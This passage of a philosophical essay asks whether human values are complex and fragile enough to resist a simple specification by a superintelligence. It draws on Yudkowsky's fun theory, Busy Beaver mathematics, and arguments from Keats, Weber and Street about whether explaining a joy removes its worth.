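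The AI then offers a human in a holodeck, a simulation that seems completely real. This person has adventures, friends and perhaps a marriage, but the friends and the spouse are simulated and have no minds. Someone must then explain to the AI that a person's beliefs should be true and that the people they love should exist. The AI next asks what makes a relationship with a real person good, and explaining that may take as long as explaining all the other subjects combined.

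A single rule meant to cover several of these corrections can also exclude things people value. "Happiness should be a response to real events" would exclude both the wire and the holodeck, but also the pleasure of reading a novel. The reader knows the novel's events didn't happen, so perhaps the rule should be that happiness mustn't depend on false beliefs. That would exclude a surprise party, because the guest of honour's friends have been lying all week. Many people would be glad to have had the party and horrified to have had the holodeck. A rule that explains the difference would need to account for what the lie was for, how long it lasted, and whether the person would forgive it.

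Arbital calls this "a very bad example", useful only for the intuition it gives. The example assumes that the AI can't guess the next correction from the earlier ones, which is close to what the thesis is meant to prove. A reader who has seen the first three corrections may already expect the fourth. The novel and the surprise party are somewhat better evidence, because they are ordinary cases in which a rule someone might seriously propose fails.

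### Fragility

Yudkowsky also claims that human value is fragile, meaning that losing a small part of the description could destroy nearly all the value. This is a separate claim, because a long description can have parts that aren't essential. LessWrong's wiki compares fragility to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect the caller to someone who is 90% similar to the caller's friend.

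The usual example is an AI that has every human value except novelty. Suppose it is planning *n* days for someone, and v(d) measures how good a day d is by all the other values. It will try to make this total as large as possible:

v(d₁) + v(d₂) + … + v(dₙ)

If a mind scored each day separately and placed no value on novelty, its best plan for a person would be to repeat the highest-scoring day until the stars went out. That day might include old friends, a swim in a lake and the solution to a problem they had worked on for years. The person's memory of it would be wiped each night if remembering would spoil it. Each day would have love, beauty and achievement in it, yet most people find the prospect dreadful. A mind that valued novelty would plan differently because the worth of each day would depend on the days before it.

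The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this example and two others of Yudkowsky's in *An even deeper atheism*. In one, people have wonderful lives inside experience machines but no contact with reality. In the other, everything flourishes except that nobody is conscious. Yudkowsky claims more generally that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value, when one might have expected 95% of it.

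The researcher Katja Grace objects, as Carlsmith reports, that these are very specific ways of being slightly wrong. Deleting consciousness from a written description of human values would change its meaning enormously, even though little of the text would change. Whether an AI would make that sort of error depends on how it got its values. Someone drawing faces from a written checklist could ruin all of them by losing the line about noses, but programs that learn faces from photographs don't leave out the nose, and their mistakes tend to be smaller and more scattered.

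Carlsmith finds the closest thing to a more formal argument in extremal Goodhart, the idea that two measures of value may agree closely in every situation anyone has met yet disagree completely about which possible world is best. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through a city and then split toward opposite ends of the map. Passengers who get off in the centre can take any of them. A superintelligence reaches the cases where the measures disagree, because it searches a much larger range of possible worlds for the one with the highest score. If its measure of value no longer tracks the true one in those cases, the world it chooses may be no better than one picked at random.

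The argument depends on the two measures diverging completely, and Carlsmith notes that nobody has explained well when or why this happens. The argument may also prove too much. People's values differ by more than a few bytes, and some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with one best experience repeated forever. If every small difference were fatal, those friends would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky's hopes as an AI that wanted only paperclips, and two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each ruin the universe by the other's standards. Carlsmith thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, which suggests that value can survive at least some differences.

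Some parts of the description seem to matter much more than others, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every loss is fatal. His *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three things whose loss would be worst, and adds that humans might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these three.

Fragility doesn't follow from complexity. A phone number is only ten digits long, but one wrong digit makes it useless, while a photograph made of millions of numbers can lose thousands of them before anyone notices. Fragility is a stronger objection to the claim that human values can be trivially satisfied than to the claim that they have a short description. If human values are fragile, a superintelligence can't satisfy them with a rough approximation, however short or long the exact description is.

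### How long could the description be?

Arbital offers a general reason to doubt that some principle will shorten the description. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings have no short program that prints them. At most about one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be printed by a program of 990 bytes or less. But this holds for strings chosen at random, and human values didn't arise that way. Data that isn't random can have a short description, and physicists have repeatedly found short laws behind long tables of measurements. The counting argument is a reason to be suspicious of any one-line theory of value, but it doesn't prove that every such theory is false.

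The variety of human life is weaker evidence that human values are complex than it seems, because simple goals can have complicated results. The rules of Go fit on an index card and the aim is to control more of the board than the opponent, yet players have written many books on openings and tactics. Someone who saw only the games might credit the players with hundreds of separate goals. The desire to survive similarly accounts for much of farming, medicine and locksmithing. A machine whose only goal was to make hedonium might have to master nuclear fusion and interstellar travel, but only as means to that goal. Complicated values can also have simple results, as when ten friends with different tastes all agree on pizza.

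The discovery pill is better evidence than any amount of cultural variety, because it supplies the pleasure of discovery without the discovery itself. If pleasure were the only goal, the lack of a real discovery would make no difference.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) draws evidence for this view from research on the brain. The research suggests that the brain can judge an object by adding up separate values for its different properties, that it often measures value against a shifting reference point, and that habit and deliberate planning produce separate valuations. These findings show that the machinery is intricate, but intricate machinery can serve a simple purpose, as when a pocket calculator uses thousands of transistors to add two and two.

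The genome gives a firmer limit. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because there are four possibilities. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A description of what people value innately can't need to be longer than this, if we take as given the cells and the womb that turn DNA into a baby.

The human genome holds about 775 megabytes of data, which would fill about 260,000 pages at 3,000 characters a page. The amount that specifies innate values must be much smaller, since the same DNA also has to account for the rest of the body. Only about 1.5% of the genome, or twelve megabytes, codes for proteins, although other stretches help control when those proteins are made. The genome therefore has ample room for values that don't fit on one page, but its size doesn't show that it contains them.

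Learning can add a great deal more. Schmidhuber's estimate of what a brain could store in a lifetime, 300 trillion bits, is nearly fifty thousand times the size of the genome. For one adult, the limit looks something like this:

description length of values ≤ genome + experience + the rules by which these produce a brain + a way to read values off the brain

Most experience presumably has no lasting effect on what a person values, so this limit is even looser than the one for innate values. It rules out very little, but it shows where the length of a description of human values would have to come from.

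### Pointing to values instead of writing them out

Someone could accept that a full account of human values would be long and still describe them briefly as "what these people would want". How long a description needs to be depends on what the reader already has. "The book on the desk" is enough to identify a long novel for someone standing at the desk, but is almost useless to someone in another city. Similarly, human values might take millions of bits to write out but only a few hundred to point to, if the AI can observe the people who hold them.

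Arbital's version of the thesis leaves open the possibility of a simple "meta" solution, which would tell the AI how to find out what people value without saying what that is. It denies only that there is a simple solution of any other kind. The best-known meta proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky suggested in 2004. Under this proposal, the AI would aim at what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

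A phrase that points to human values may have to be longer than it looks. Muehlhauser and Helm consider a machine with the goal of satisfying human desires as fully as possible. Because human desires are inconsistent and often conflict, the machine might find it easier to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. The goal could be limited to the desires people have now, but some people want to lose one of those desires, such as a craving for cake, and would be grateful for help.

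The machine also can't learn people's values simply by asking, because people can be wrong about why they prefer things. In an experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed, and the others explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One said he liked the woman's smile, though the woman he had actually picked was solemn. The phrase "what these people would want" therefore doesn't specify whose answer counts, how much thought should come first, or which mistakes should be corrected. According to Arbital, nobody yet knows a simple rule for deriving people's true values from observations of them.

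There may even be a short description that doesn't depend on having people to point to. Arbital describes a tiny program that reruns evolution repeatedly, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one much like humanity, and then reads off what that species values. Measured by description length alone, human values would then be simple, just as the table of shortest solutions to the Cube is simple. Arbital excludes such programs because they would need an impossible amount of computing and would create and destroy countless thinking beings, so the thesis covers only descriptions that someone could use.

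None of this shows that human joys are simple procedures. A short phrase can refer to a complex novel, and an AI that used a short phrase to identify human values would still find everything on Frankena's list among them.

A more serious objection to the thesis is that human values might become simpler if people could think them through. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest this, although they think those values are complex as they stand. They ask whether someone free to choose their own preferences would still demand regular ice cream. The brain also contains plenty of complexity that people wouldn't miss, such as a weakness for slot machines. People who discarded all of that might be left with values that have a short description. But it is hard to imagine most of them discarding friendship or the wish to know the truth, which are among the hardest values to define.

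A superintelligence might learn human values even if they have no short description. Arbital compares defining worthwhile happiness by hand to writing a rule that recognises cats in pictures, and describes both as impossible. Programmers never found a usable rule for cats, but neural networks trained on labelled photographs now recognise them routinely, using millions of learned numbers. The complexity of human values is therefore a reason to reject the simplicity claim but not the capture claim, since a phone can store 775 megabytes and a superintelligence could store vastly more.

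A learner could still fail for lack of evidence. One concern, described on Arbital, is that the available examples might determine 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description and leave the other 50 undetermined. The woman with the Cube may have solved it on hundreds of evenings, but nobody has ever offered her a pill that gives the satisfaction without the solving, so a record of those evenings might not show whether she would take it. People disagree about whether AI models that already predict human judgements well have overcome this problem.

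## The view that fun grows with the mind that seeks it

If people value novelty for its own sake, they could eventually run out of it, however well a superintelligence satisfied their other wishes. In his fun theory essays, which are about what could make very long lives worth living, Yudkowsky argues that they wouldn't. He calls the activities that a mind could find worthwhile and enjoyable its fun space, and his main claim is that this space grows as the mind does.

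*Complex Novelty* is a reply to Peer, the character in the novel *Permutation City* who carves table legs. Peer lives as software, and a part of him called his exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals. At present he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching his two hundred thousandth leg. Yudkowsky finds the passage "utterly horrifying".

Yudkowsky says Peer might as well have chosen tic-tac-toe, since Peer enjoys carving table legs only because he altered his mind. Peer also learns nothing from the 162,329th leg that he hadn't learned from the others. Yudkowsky could see himself carving one leg, if there were something non-obvious to learn from it.

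Yudkowsky takes the story to imply that after group theory, opera and the brain, nothing better than carving table legs is left. One commenter disagreed because the exoself chooses at random and may have landed on carving after several harder pursuits. Another defended the carving itself, suggesting that on the 89,402nd leg Peer might find something crawling in the wood and have to rethink his whole theory of table legs. But this defence accepts Yudkowsky's standard, since it makes carving worthwhile only because Peer might learn something.

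### Old problems close and new ones open

Problems become less fun as you learn from them, so a quick learner runs out of fun sooner. If the set of problems never changed, Peer's best plan would be to become so stupid and so bad at generalising that every table leg was an exciting challenge.

The stock of problems worth a mind's time changes with the mind's abilities. Chimpanzees can spend their lives on tasks that would bore a person, but Yudkowsky would bet against anyone teaching one to solve a Rubik's Cube. Worthwhile problems are neither trivial nor impossible, and learning makes some problems trivial while bringing others within reach. Someone who has solved the Cube will find the next one less interesting, but will also find it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics that describes how the Cube's moves combine.

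Yudkowsky thinks a bigger or better-designed brain has more fun available to it, because some insights don't fit in a small brain. He notes that Egan seems to believe humans can understand anything understandable. If Egan is right, a greater mind would only work through the same problems faster, and Peer's situation becomes easier to imagine.

In 2002, Yudkowsky suggested that fun space grows exponentially with intelligence, judging by the step from apes to humans, but admitted that he didn't have the mathematics to show it. By 2008 he was arguing that much slower growth would be enough. For example, a mind of size N might be able to represent all 2ᴺ problems that fit in N bits but enjoy only N² of them.

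| Size of mind (N) | Problems it can represent (2ᴺ) | Problems it enjoys (N²) | Share it enjoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 900 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1,600 | 1 in 690 million |

Going from 20 to 30 more than doubles the number of enjoyable problems, while their share falls sharply. A superintelligence could therefore find almost everything dull or impossible, including every puzzle that people enjoy, and still have more fun available to it than people do.

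These numbers are small because the minds are small. A mind of a billion bits (N = 10⁹), or 125 megabytes, would have 10¹⁸ enjoyable problems. At one a second, they would last 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

The formula leaves out how quickly a mind learns. If a mind of size N solves N problems a year, the smaller mind's 400 problems last twenty years and the larger mind's 900 last thirty. If speed instead grows with the cube of N, so that the smaller mind solves 8 a year and the larger one 27, the 400 last fifty years and the 900 only about thirty-three. For the larger mind's fun to last longer, fun space has to grow faster than the speed of learning, and nobody knows how to measure either.

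Yudkowsky thinks people would keep growing and move on from each level with nearly all its fun unexplored. He plays computer games by killing every monster to collect every experience point, so to him this is as much tragedy as a better life could need.

### The Busy Beaver argument

More problems may not mean more insights. The number of ideas as deep as the operator in Rubik's Cube might be limited, and once a mind had found them all, it would be left with trivial discoveries like 845 × 109 = 92,105. Yudkowsky uses the Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, to suggest that deep ideas never run out.

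The problem concerns Turing machines, simple computers that move along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A machine has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Some machines stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver value S(N) is the largest number of steps that a machine with N states and two symbols can take, starting from a blank tape, before it stops. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

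No program can compute S(N) for every N. If one could, it could be used to tell whether any given machine ever stops, because a machine still running after S(N) steps will run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question for all machines. A mind studying larger and larger machines would therefore keep meeting some that its existing methods couldn't settle. This counts against the fear that a great enough mind would see every problem as the same, since no single method solves them all.

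When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, people believed that S(5) was 47,176,870, but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved it, using software that checks every step of a proof. There are almost 17 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in how their states are labelled or in rules they never use. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789 to examine. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop, and another counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence.

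Only about one machine in fourteen million needed its own argument, so a mind good at generalising would find nearly all of them repetitive. But the exceptions were surprising, though nobody had designed them to be. Allen Brady, who proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove S(5).

The sixth value remains unknown. On 30 October 2026, according to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, 608 machines were still undecided, counting equivalent machines once, although AI had helped with many of the recent cases. One difficult machine, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly applies this rule:

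- if x is even, replace it with 3x/2
- if x is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2

The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A rough calculation puts the chance of this below one in 10^224,000,000, but it doesn't prove that Antihydra never stops.

In 2008 the best lower bound for S(6) had 2,880 digits. Searchers have since found a machine that runs much longer. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that the numbers involved are physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

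Whether a larger machine stops can also depend on a question that mathematicians already consider deep. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and there is a 25-state machine that stops only if the conjecture is false. Anyone who worked out S(25) would therefore have to settle the conjecture. Blanchard and colleagues explain that by 748 states, the standard axioms of set theory can't prove the value, so a mind that got that far would need new principles.

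Yudkowsky calls the argument suggestive, not conclusive. He thinks appeals to results like Turing's and Gödel's are dangerous in debate, and that they support the idea of endless deep insights only by loose analogy. Turing's theorem shows that no single method is enough, but not that each new method will be interesting. Some machines may run for a very long time for reasons that teach us nothing. The search would also take far longer than any physical mind could last. Yudkowsky grants that someone might accept all the mathematics and still not want to spend eternity on slightly larger Turing machines.

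### Boredom at different levels

A mind with endless problems might still get bored watching itself solve them, as Carol does when she works through a superintelligence's computation by hand. Yudkowsky points out that the superintelligence, unlike Carol, doesn't have to give each step its whole attention. Bringing every step to conscious attention would itself take a huge amount of computing, so it would probably do this rarely. It might have a sense, somewhat like sight, that monitors its low-level workings and alerts it only to unusual events.

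A person's visual cortex processes signals all day, but this repetition doesn't bore the person. A mind that could redesign itself could likewise make sure that predictable small steps never bored the mind as a whole.

This sounds uncomfortably like what Peer did when he edited his mind to put up with repetition. *In Praise of Boredom* suggests how to distinguish the two cases. Some repetition happens at a very low level, such as breathing or switching transistors, and supports everything else a mind does. Other things stay the same at a very high level, such as caring about other minds or learning from evidence, and leave room for immense variety. Someone who got bored with learning from evidence and decided to believe everything on the message board 4chan would not gain any worthwhile novelty.

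Yudkowsky thinks people should seek novelty between these levels, in the particular things they learn, make and play. Peer turned off his boredom at exactly that level. Small differences don't count as novelty there either, so replaying the same stage of a video game forever would still be repetitive if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time.

The essay also describes a nightmare about a conscious version of Deep Blue. Every game seems new to this machine until it can watch its own program run. It then sees the same routines scoring positions and ordering moves, whatever the opponent does. Yudkowsky admits to a "small unreasonable fear" that fully understanding intelligence would do the same to him. He doesn't expect it to, because knowing roughly what a brain does is different from watching every step, and because he already knows the mathematical rule for updating beliefs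 and hasn't grown bored of learning.

One commenter proposed a simpler rule that people don't get bored with things they do only as a means to something else. Nobody playing a Mario game tires of jumping while trying to finish the level. The rule explains why people don't get bored with breathing or thinking, but it might also excuse Peer, who could say that carving each table leg is a means to reaching two hundred thousand.

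Intelligence doesn't automatically produce boredom. Yudkowsky imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would look for better methods as long as searching helped it make more, then use the best one indefinitely. Humans evolved boredom partly because it made them explore, but they now value novelty even when it brings no other benefit. A superintelligence that didn't value novelty in this way could find the Cube trivial without being bored by it.

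### Games across gaps in intelligence

A superintelligence that found the Cube boring would learn something about its own relation to the puzzle. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues, 2016) explores this relation through the games that adults play with children, experts with novices, and people with animals.

Adults can easily play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and then every game is a draw. Children still enjoy it because they have something to work out, and an adult may draw or lose on purpose to keep a child interested. The game designer Raph Koster, whom Isaksen and colleagues cite, holds that a game is fun only as long as the player learns from it, which is close to Schmidhuber's idea of compression progress. On Koster's view, whether a game is trivial depends on the player as well as the game, so the child's fun can be real even if an adult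 finds tic-tac-toe trivial.

Players of very different ability can also share a game. In Go, the weaker player can begin with extra stones on the board. In tee-ball, the ball sits on a post so that small children can hit it. A superintelligence could accept a handicap or make simplified versions of its own games for people. It might also design a game for a group of people, watch them play, and keep changing the game to hold their interest.

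That makes it more plausible that a superintelligence could trivially satisfy human values, because an adult can entertain a child at tic-tac-toe with very little effort. But children grow up and start wanting harder games. If people grew as Yudkowsky hopes, a superintelligence entertaining them would have to keep up, though it might still find this easy if it were far enough ahead.

Isaksen and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might want to play with people in order to study them, since it could find the details of their behaviour as puzzling as people often find those of simpler animals. If so, the capture claim would be false, at least at first. But this is speculation by analogy, and the same analogies include bullfighting and cockfighting, in which someone can know very well what an animal enjoys and still use it for sport.

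### Is new insight enough?

One commenter on *Complex Novelty* couldn't see why solving the "n-th random irrelevant mathematical problem" was better than making another table leg. By Yudkowsky's standard, it is better only if it teaches something. But the complaint would still apply to problems that teach something, because if machines met every need, most problems would exist only for people to solve. Another reader asked how wireheading differs from fun that changes nothing in the outside world.

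Someone in the same discussion replied that wireheading lacks challenge, novelty, emotion and other people. The philosopher Bernard Suits, who described playing a game as choosing to face unnecessary obstacles, would not have considered artificial challenges worthless either. Hundreds of people joined discussions for the Busy Beaver project, a real example of such a challenge, and most contributors had no academic affiliation. Their work had no obvious practical use, but they cared enough to continue it for two years.

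It is harder to explain why Peer's artificial passion is worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2002, Yudkowsky proposed attaching human drives to new kinds of problem. The pleasure of food, for example, comes from a limited range of tastes, so someone would eventually run out of new meals, even if the list were very long. They might instead get that kind of pleasure from an open-ended series of puzzles, with smaller rewards for each stage of a solution.

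Yudkowsky conceded that a drive to solve puzzles instead of eating would still be "arbitrary", but added that the human taste for fat is arbitrary too. Peer could defend his interest in table legs the same way, and one commenter did so for him, arguing that no alternative would be more meaningful. Yudkowsky's objection to Peer therefore depends on valuing novelty, and someone who doesn't value novelty has little reason to accept the objection.

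Many people also seem to enjoy things that teach them very little. Readers mentioned bowling, playing Mario Kart thousands of times, and a mathematics professor who makes one archery bow after another. A tennis player wrote that hitting a ball around was boring until they had an opponent of similar skill. Yudkowsky says that *Complex Novelty* deals with only one dimension of fun, so these cases don't refute it, but they show that people would need more than a supply of new insights.

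Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, try to make room for both kinds of enjoyment. They treat fun as depending on a mind and a piece of information:

fun = the mind can understand the information AND (the information is new to it OR it enjoys the process)

A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Someone who returns to a favourite painting in a different mood has process fun, and so does a widow who plays her wedding song. Washing the dishes usually provides neither. If people can enjoy the same things again, they may not need an endless supply of insights. But Peer's carving would also count as fun, because he enjoys the process.

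The formula also overstates how fun novelty is. Taken literally, it implies that every new fact is fun for anyone able to understand it, including the product of 845 and 109. Ziesche and Yampolskiy themselves say that people find many new things boring. They also admit that they can't prove fun space is infinite, overall or for any human mind.

A further objection is that people could use up one another's novelty. A commenter argued that if people could copy insights directly from one brain to another, an insight would be fun only if it was new to everyone, because copying it would take no effort and working it out the slow way would be a pretence. In the earlier example, 10¹⁸ problems kept one mind busy for 32 billion years. If a billion such minds shared the problems and each problem could be solved only once, the supply would last 32 years. According to a review, *deep utopia* (2024),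 Bostrom spends many pages of his book *Deep Utopia* on the similar question of whether long lives and astronomical populations would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting.

People today often enjoy working out things that others already know. One reader of *Complex Novelty* called solving a Rubik's Cube without a book the highlight of seventh grade, and Yudkowsky worked on his own Cube for months before borrowing a book. But a book of moves still leaves the reader with something to understand, while a copied insight might not. The objection is strongest for people who want to be the first to discover something, because each discovery can have only one first discoverer, however large fun space is.

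## The view that explaining a joy does not remove its worth

An endless supply of fun would be of little use to a mind that stopped caring about things once it understood them. According to the devaluation claim, that mind would be right to stop caring. The best-known complaint that understanding spoils things is about rainbows.

### The rainbow and the ghost

In *Lamia*, by the English poet John Keats, a young man named Lycius is about to marry Lamia, a serpent in the shape of a woman. At the wedding feast, his old teacher, the philosopher Apollonius, calls her a serpent. She vanishes with a scream, and Lycius dies that night. Just before Apollonius exposes her, Keats complains that all charms vanish at the touch of "cold philosophy", which in his day included physics. He says it will clip an angel's wings, empty the mine of gnomes and "unweave a rainbow", which now belongs in "the dull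 catalogue of common things".

The biologist Richard Dawkins took the title of his 1998 book *Unweaving the Rainbow* from these lines and argued there that science adds to people's wonder. Splitting sunlight into its colours led to spectroscopy, which astronomers use to find out what stars are made of. But someone could find spectroscopy thrilling and still enjoy rainbows less than before, so a new pleasure doesn't show that the old one survives.

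Yudkowsky objects that the rainbow doesn't belong on Keats's list, because it still exists after physicists explained it. The gnomes in the mine, which physicists explained away, never existed. Yudkowsky tells the two cases apart by tracing what causes a belief. Someone believes they are wearing socks because light bounces off the socks into their eyes, so the explanation of the belief includes the socks. A traveller who sees a mirage in the desert believes there is a lake, but no lake caused that belief.

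A rainbow forms when sunlight bends as it enters raindrops, reflects off the back and bends again on the way out. Red light is brightest at about 42 degrees from the point opposite the Sun, and violet at about 40, so a person with the Sun behind them sees coloured arcs. Anyone who understands this can work out where to look for the rainbow. By contrast, a family that hears knocking in the attic might decide that the house is haunted. If a plumber then finds that the hot-water pipes knock as they cool, this explains both the noise and the family's belief without a ghost.

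Lycius's love, like the haunting, involves a false belief. He takes Lamia for a child of the gods and has never asked her name, and Apollonius destroys that belief. But Lamia also fears that a moment's thought is enough to end passion, even if it refutes nothing.

Yudkowsky suspects that Keats couldn't have said why a rainbow is curved, and had only heard that somebody knew. Being told that science has explained rainbows gives a person a reason to find them dull, but not the pleasure of understanding them. This doesn't account for every such complaint, because Mark Twain had a similar one about something he understood very well. In *Life on the Mississippi*, he recalls that the river lost its romance once he had trained as a steamboat pilot. A red sunset then meant wind tomorrow, and a pretty mark on the water meant a reef that could sink a boat.

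Twain's loss was real, but his passengers could still enjoy the sunset, and he didn't accuse them of making a mistake. If the devaluation claim is right, they were making one. Experiments could show how often explaining a pleasure dulls it, but they wouldn't settle whether the pleasure deserved to be dulled.

Some people seem to want things only while they are out of reach. Yudkowsky, in *Joy In The Merely Real*, imagines a world where zoos have dragons and zebras exist only in legend. Such people would ignore the dragons and chase rumours of zebras. The LessWrong wiki's *Joy in the merely real* adds that nothing is mysterious in itself, because mystery comes from the observer's ignorance. Taking joy in what is real is good advice for avoiding disappointment, but people can't simply decide what fills them with wonder, and the advice doesn't show that the zebra-chaser is wrong about anything.

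### Love, jokes and music

Suppose a superintelligence traces every signal in a man's brain as he makes tea for his sick wife. Years of such acts have led her to believe he loves her, and he did them out of concern for her. The superintelligence's account would still include that concern, described as a pattern of activity in his brain. If he were after her money instead, the account would include no such concern, and her belief would be false. Both accounts describe a mechanism, but she has reason to grieve only over the second, because it shows that he acted for money.

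Jokes are similar. If Schmidhuber is right that the "Four Big F's" joke amuses people by saving them bits, they are still amused. A different kind of discovery can give people good reason to stop laughing. For example, people who laugh at a news story about a burglar stuck in a chimney may stop when they learn that he died, because they had assumed that nobody was hurt.

Creative ideas have long seemed to come from outside the person who has them. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber observes that ideas arrive unpredictably, perhaps during a cigar on the sofa or a walk up a gentle slope, and that hard work prepares for them but can't force them. Neuroscience might convince a poet that no goddess dictated her verses, but the verses would be the same.

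After hearing the computer program EMI imitate Chopin, Hofstadter feared he would have to reassess what he had heard in Chopin's own music. A listener who thinks EMI's mazurka expresses one man's sorrow is wrong, because nobody felt that sorrow. But a complete account of Chopin's brain would include whatever Chopin felt. If Hofstadter answered that feelings produced by very simple machinery are worth less, his objection would apply only to simple mechanisms.

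### The argument in steps

The general argument against the devaluation claim is short:

1. Everything real works by some mechanism.
2. If having a mechanism took away a thing's worth, nothing real would have any worth.
3. Some real things have worth.
4. So having a mechanism doesn't take away a thing's worth.

The claim that everything real has a mechanism may have exceptions. An electron has no known parts, so it may have no mechanism in the sense of parts that work together, and some philosophers think that no physical mechanism produces conscious experience. Neither possible exception supports the devaluation claim. No joy consists of a single electron, and if the feeling of pleasure has no mechanism, a superintelligence can't devalue it by finding one.

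Some pleasures depend on ignorance, but not necessarily on ignorance of how they work. Readers of a detective novel lose the suspense if someone tells them who the murderer is, but a psychologist who has studied suspense for thirty years can still wonder who did it. This answers an opponent who might say that things keep their worth only while people don't know the mechanism behind them.

Another opponent might say that having a mechanism only reduces a thing's worth. But if all real things lost the same share of their worth, they would still rank in the same order, and people would have as much reason as before to prefer a friendship to a paperclip.

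Nihilists, who think that nothing has worth, would reject the third step. On their view, the woman's love of her Rubik's Cube was worthless before anyone explained it, so the explanation did not remove any worth.

The argument therefore defeats the complaint that a joy is "just neurons firing", because that complaint applies equally to everything anyone has ever enjoyed. It doesn't show that every mechanism is harmless, since the husband's interest in money still counts against his kindness.

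### Weber's disenchanted world

Weber's lecture describes a broader loss, which he calls disenchantment. People come to believe that no mysterious forces are at work and that they can in principle master everything by calculation. This belief doesn't require them to know more about the things around them. Passengers on a streetcar usually have no idea what makes it move, but they believe they could find out if they wished. A superintelligence that had actually done the calculations would take disenchantment about as far as it could go.

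People did lose something when they stopped believing in spirits they could ask for help. Weber quotes the naturalist Jan Swammerdam, who offered the anatomy of a louse as proof of God's providence. Someone who admired the louse as God's handiwork, and now thinks natural selection produced it unaided, has lost what they admired, though an entomologist who simply loved its fine structure has lost nothing. For many people, the joys that rested on providence were among the most important in their lives, so it would be glib to dismiss the loss of them all as if it were like losing a belief in gnomes.

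Weber also thinks that science can't show whether anything is worthwhile. Doctors can keep a patient alive without asking whether the life is worth living, and scholars of art can study how works come about without asking whether art should exist. If facts alone can't settle whether a string quartet is worth hearing, a description of vibrating strings and auditory nerves can't show that it isn't. A superintelligence would also need some view about value to reach either verdict.

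The lecture's most troubling argument comes from the novelist Leo Tolstoy. He held that Abraham, or a peasant of the past, could die satisfied because no puzzles remained that he wished to solve. People who live amid endless progress see only a tiny part of it, and everything they learn is provisional. They die with nothing completed, so Tolstoy concludes that their deaths, and therefore their lives, are meaningless. If he is right, Yudkowsky's growing fun space makes this problem worse.

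But someone who has read two hundred good books hasn't wasted their time because the library holds a million more. Weber also says in his lecture that scientists expect their work to be out of date in ten, twenty or fifty years, whereas nothing ever surpasses a fully achieved work of art. Tolstoy's complaint is therefore stronger against the joys of research than against those of listening to music. In both cases, the complaint is about how much remains to learn, and it would be the same if none of it turned out to be mechanical.

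### Where values come from

An opponent can apply Yudkowsky's test to worth itself. People may believe that friendship is good partly because their ancestors had more children as a result of having allies. The fact that friendship is good need not be among the causes of that belief. If it isn't, the worth of friendship looks more like the ghost, which was explained away, than the rainbow, which is still real after being explained.

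Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes an argument of this kind against realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. Across many cultures, people think they should look after their children and repay kindness. Creatures with the opposite inclinations would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might have felt that killing another man's children was sometimes called for. Street challenges realists to explain how natural selection is related to the truth about value.

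If evolution's influence on our values has no relation to independent truths about value, Street argues, our values could match those truths only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. In Street's view, careful thought can't fix the problem, because people can test their value judgements only against other value judgements, which evolution has also influenced.

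Realists could reply that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise what was truly good. Street considers this poor science because there is a simpler explanation. The judgement that parents should help their children worked much like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It linked a situation to a useful response, and would have done so whether or not it was true. Street adds that any good scientific explanation of people's values, evolutionary or not, would raise the same problem. A superintelligence might have such an explanation for every human value.

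Street prefers the view that value depends on the attitudes of the people who value things, and doesn't conclude that nothing matters. On this view, breaking a bone is bad because people take it to be bad, and would still do so after checking that judgement against everything else they care about. People can still be mistaken, for example if they hold a prejudice that wouldn't survive such checking. Learning where an attitude came from doesn't by itself remove the value, because the value never depended on the attitude matching an independent fact. Street's argument therefore supports the devaluation claim only if worth has to be independent of everyone's attitudes.

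In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, one of several realist replies, Skarsaune assumes that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it. Evolution led people to value food, sex and their children's welfare largely by making these things pleasant. If pleasure is usually good, making them pleasant also made them good, so beliefs in their goodness are mostly true even though nobody evolved an ability to detect goodness. If pleasure isn't usually good, Skarsaune accepts that many or most beliefs about value are probably false.

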